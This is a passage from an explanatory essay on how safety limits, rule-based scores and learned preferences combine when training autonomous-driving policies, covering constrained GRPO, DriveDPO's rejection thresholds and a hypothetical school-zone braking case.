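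In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found a problem with using this method in GRPO. If a developer subtracts the penalty from the rewards before normalising them, one bad plan makes the group's standard deviation very large, and dividing by it almost erases the differences among the other plans. They instead normalise the reward and the cost separately, then combine them using weights that add up to 1. The table shows both methods for four plans, with a penalty of 10 in the first method and three-quarters of the weight on the cost in the second.

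| Comfort reward | Pedestrian jumps back? | Advantage, penalty subtracted first | Advantage, normalised separately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Yes | −1.73 | −0.96 |
| 0.6 | No | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | No | 0.53 | 0.10 |

Both methods discourage the first plan. Among the other three, the gap between the most and least comfortable is about 0.1 with the first method and 0.45 with the second. If the penalty rose to 100, the first gap would shrink to about 0.01, and the policy would learn almost nothing about comfort from any group that included a dangerous plan. Raising the penalty for one safety limit would weaken the others in the same way.

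Girgis and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where the policy had to reach a goal while limiting how often it stepped on lava or ran its battery low. Normalising separately made learning more stable. They also report that on a driving benchmark, their method kept closer to the specified limits and performed the task as well or better. *CRLLK* (2025) applied constrained training to lane keeping, with limits on lane and collision costs, and tested it in simulation and in the real world. Its reward was the distance travelled, so the experiment didn't show how a limit would work alongside riders' preferences.

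### What an average limit permits

The limit in the crosswalk example applies to the average over all crosswalks. A policy that drives on in 21% of cases and slows down in the rest makes pedestrians jump back in 0.5% of cases, exactly the limit. Ignoring the KL penalty, this is the best policy under the constraint, because riders prefer to drive on. A policy could also meet the limit by never yielding outside a particular school and yielding almost everywhere else.

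*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two methods that apply the limit to each situation. The first varies the penalty by situation, so the penalty can keep rising outside the school until the car yields there too. The second adds a *safety layer* that checks each action before the car takes it and, if the predicted cost is too high, substitutes the closest action that meets the limit. Both methods would make the car slow down at every crosswalk in the example. But both rely on estimates of the cost, so the car will still drive on if the estimate doesn't account for the pedestrian.

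*VLM-SAFE* (2025) argues that a cost threshold doesn't account for the whole driving context. It uses a vision-language model to give each situation a safety score. This could help the car recognise that it is passing a school at the end of the school day, but it also makes safety depend on the model, whose errors the driving policy can exploit.

Training with a limit doesn't guarantee that the finished policy will meet it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) makes this criticism of *Safe RLHF* and seeks a guarantee that holds with high probability. Such a guarantee is hard to establish for crashes because they are so rare. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million kilometres, a developer would need about 3 million kilometres of driving without a crash. Showing with the same confidence that pedestrians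 have to jump back at fewer than 0.5% of crosswalks would take only about 600 crosswalks without an incident. Limits on near misses and failures to yield are therefore easier to check, although a low rate of near misses doesn't prove that the crash rate is also low.

### Multiplying, ranking and filtering

Under NAVSIM's multiplication, a plan that hits another road user scores 0, but training raises the average score over many scenes. Suppose one policy scores 0.95 in 99% of scenes and crashes in the other 1%, while another always scores 0.90 and never crashes. The first averages 0.94, so training favours it, even though at 15 m/s it would crash about once every 6 kilometres. Multiplication prevents comfort from making up for a crash within one scene, but a crash still lowers the total by no more than that scene's score.

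Ranked rules don't allow this exchange. If avoiding harm to pedestrians comes first, the car slows down at the crosswalk no matter how many riders want to drive on. But under a strict ranking, staying parked would also rank above driving, because a parked car is less likely to hit anyone. Ranking works better for rules that a car either keeps or breaks, such as stopping for a school bus, than for probabilities that never reach zero.

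The racing game by Kazantzidis and colleagues gives some evidence of what happens when a reward model learns the ranking from people. Adding safety reasons to the comparisons kept the car off the grass more, and stronger training targets for comparisons with those reasons generally made it safer still. On a narrower track, this car tried to stay on the road even when it barely fitted, and at very sharp turns it sometimes stopped instead of touching the grass.

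However, when the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass, the car drove much worse. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. A rule that used the car's position on a map would not have been affected by the change in colours.

Shang and colleagues keep safety separate in DriveDPO by rejecting trajectories that look human but score badly on NAVSIM's rules. For each scene, the policy samples 1,024 trajectories from a fixed set of 8,192, and only those that score below 0.3 can be rejected. Preference training with these rejected trajectories raised the average score from 88.8 to 90.0. Rejecting the trajectory with the worst combined score for safety and similarity to the human path raised it only to 89.3, probably because those trajectories were too obviously bad to teach the policy much.

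The threshold of 0.3 catches collisions with other road users and departures from the drivable area, since both score 0, but it misses many near misses. A plan that fails the time-to-collision test but makes full progress and passes the comfort test scores 7/12, or about 0.58, so it can't be the rejected trajectory even if it would frighten the people involved. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't capture every risk. To discourage near misses, a developer could reject any plan that fails the time-to-collision test, whatever its total score.

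### What the rules leave out

Shang and colleagues also trained policies on human driving alone, on the rule score alone, and on both, before any preference training. Higher numbers are better.

| Training signal | No collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human driving | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rule score | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
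| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |

The policy trained only on rules did worse on collisions than the one that copied human drivers. Shang and colleagues say it drove aggressively because it ignored human intent. The human drivers' paths evidently contained safety information that the policy hadn't learned from the rules. This result counts against leaving safety entirely to rules, although it is evidence only for learning from demonstrations, not from comparisons.

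Yang and colleagues point out that a car often has several feasible plans and must choose the most appropriate one. Suppose someone stands near a crosswalk looking at a phone. Slowing a little is courteous, but stopping completely may hold up traffic for a person who doesn't intend to cross. Or suppose a car could merge into a three-second gap or wait for a four-second one. Neither merge causes a collision, but the driver behind may have to brake if the car takes the shorter gap. No traffic rule specifies exactly how long the gap should be, and the right length probably depends on the speed, the weather and how long the car has been waiting.

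Comparisons suit these decisions well. The decisions come up on ordinary trips, so 10,000 clips would include plenty of them, and people can see most of what matters on a recording. The driver behind and the person at the crosswalk should also have a say, since they bear some of the consequences.

Learned preferences might also help with decisions that come before an emergency. A Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that a federal investigation followed. According to Tech Brew, the child had minor injuries, and Waymo claimed that its car braked more quickly than a human driver probably would have. Even if that is right, it leaves open how fast a car should go near a school before any child steps out.

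In a hypothetical case, a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car passing a school, and the car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². From 5 m/s, it stops with about 2 metres to spare. From 8 m/s, it hits the child at about 4 m/s. Both speeds might be legal, and on most days no child would step out, so neither car would break a safety rule. Parents and residents could compare clips of cars passing the school at different speeds, and a car could learn from their answers to slow down there.

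A limit and a learned reward can work together at the crosswalk. A limit that applies at every crosswalk would rule out driving on, even though most riders prefer that the car do so. Comparisons made by pedestrians as well as riders could then help decide how early the car should start to slow down.
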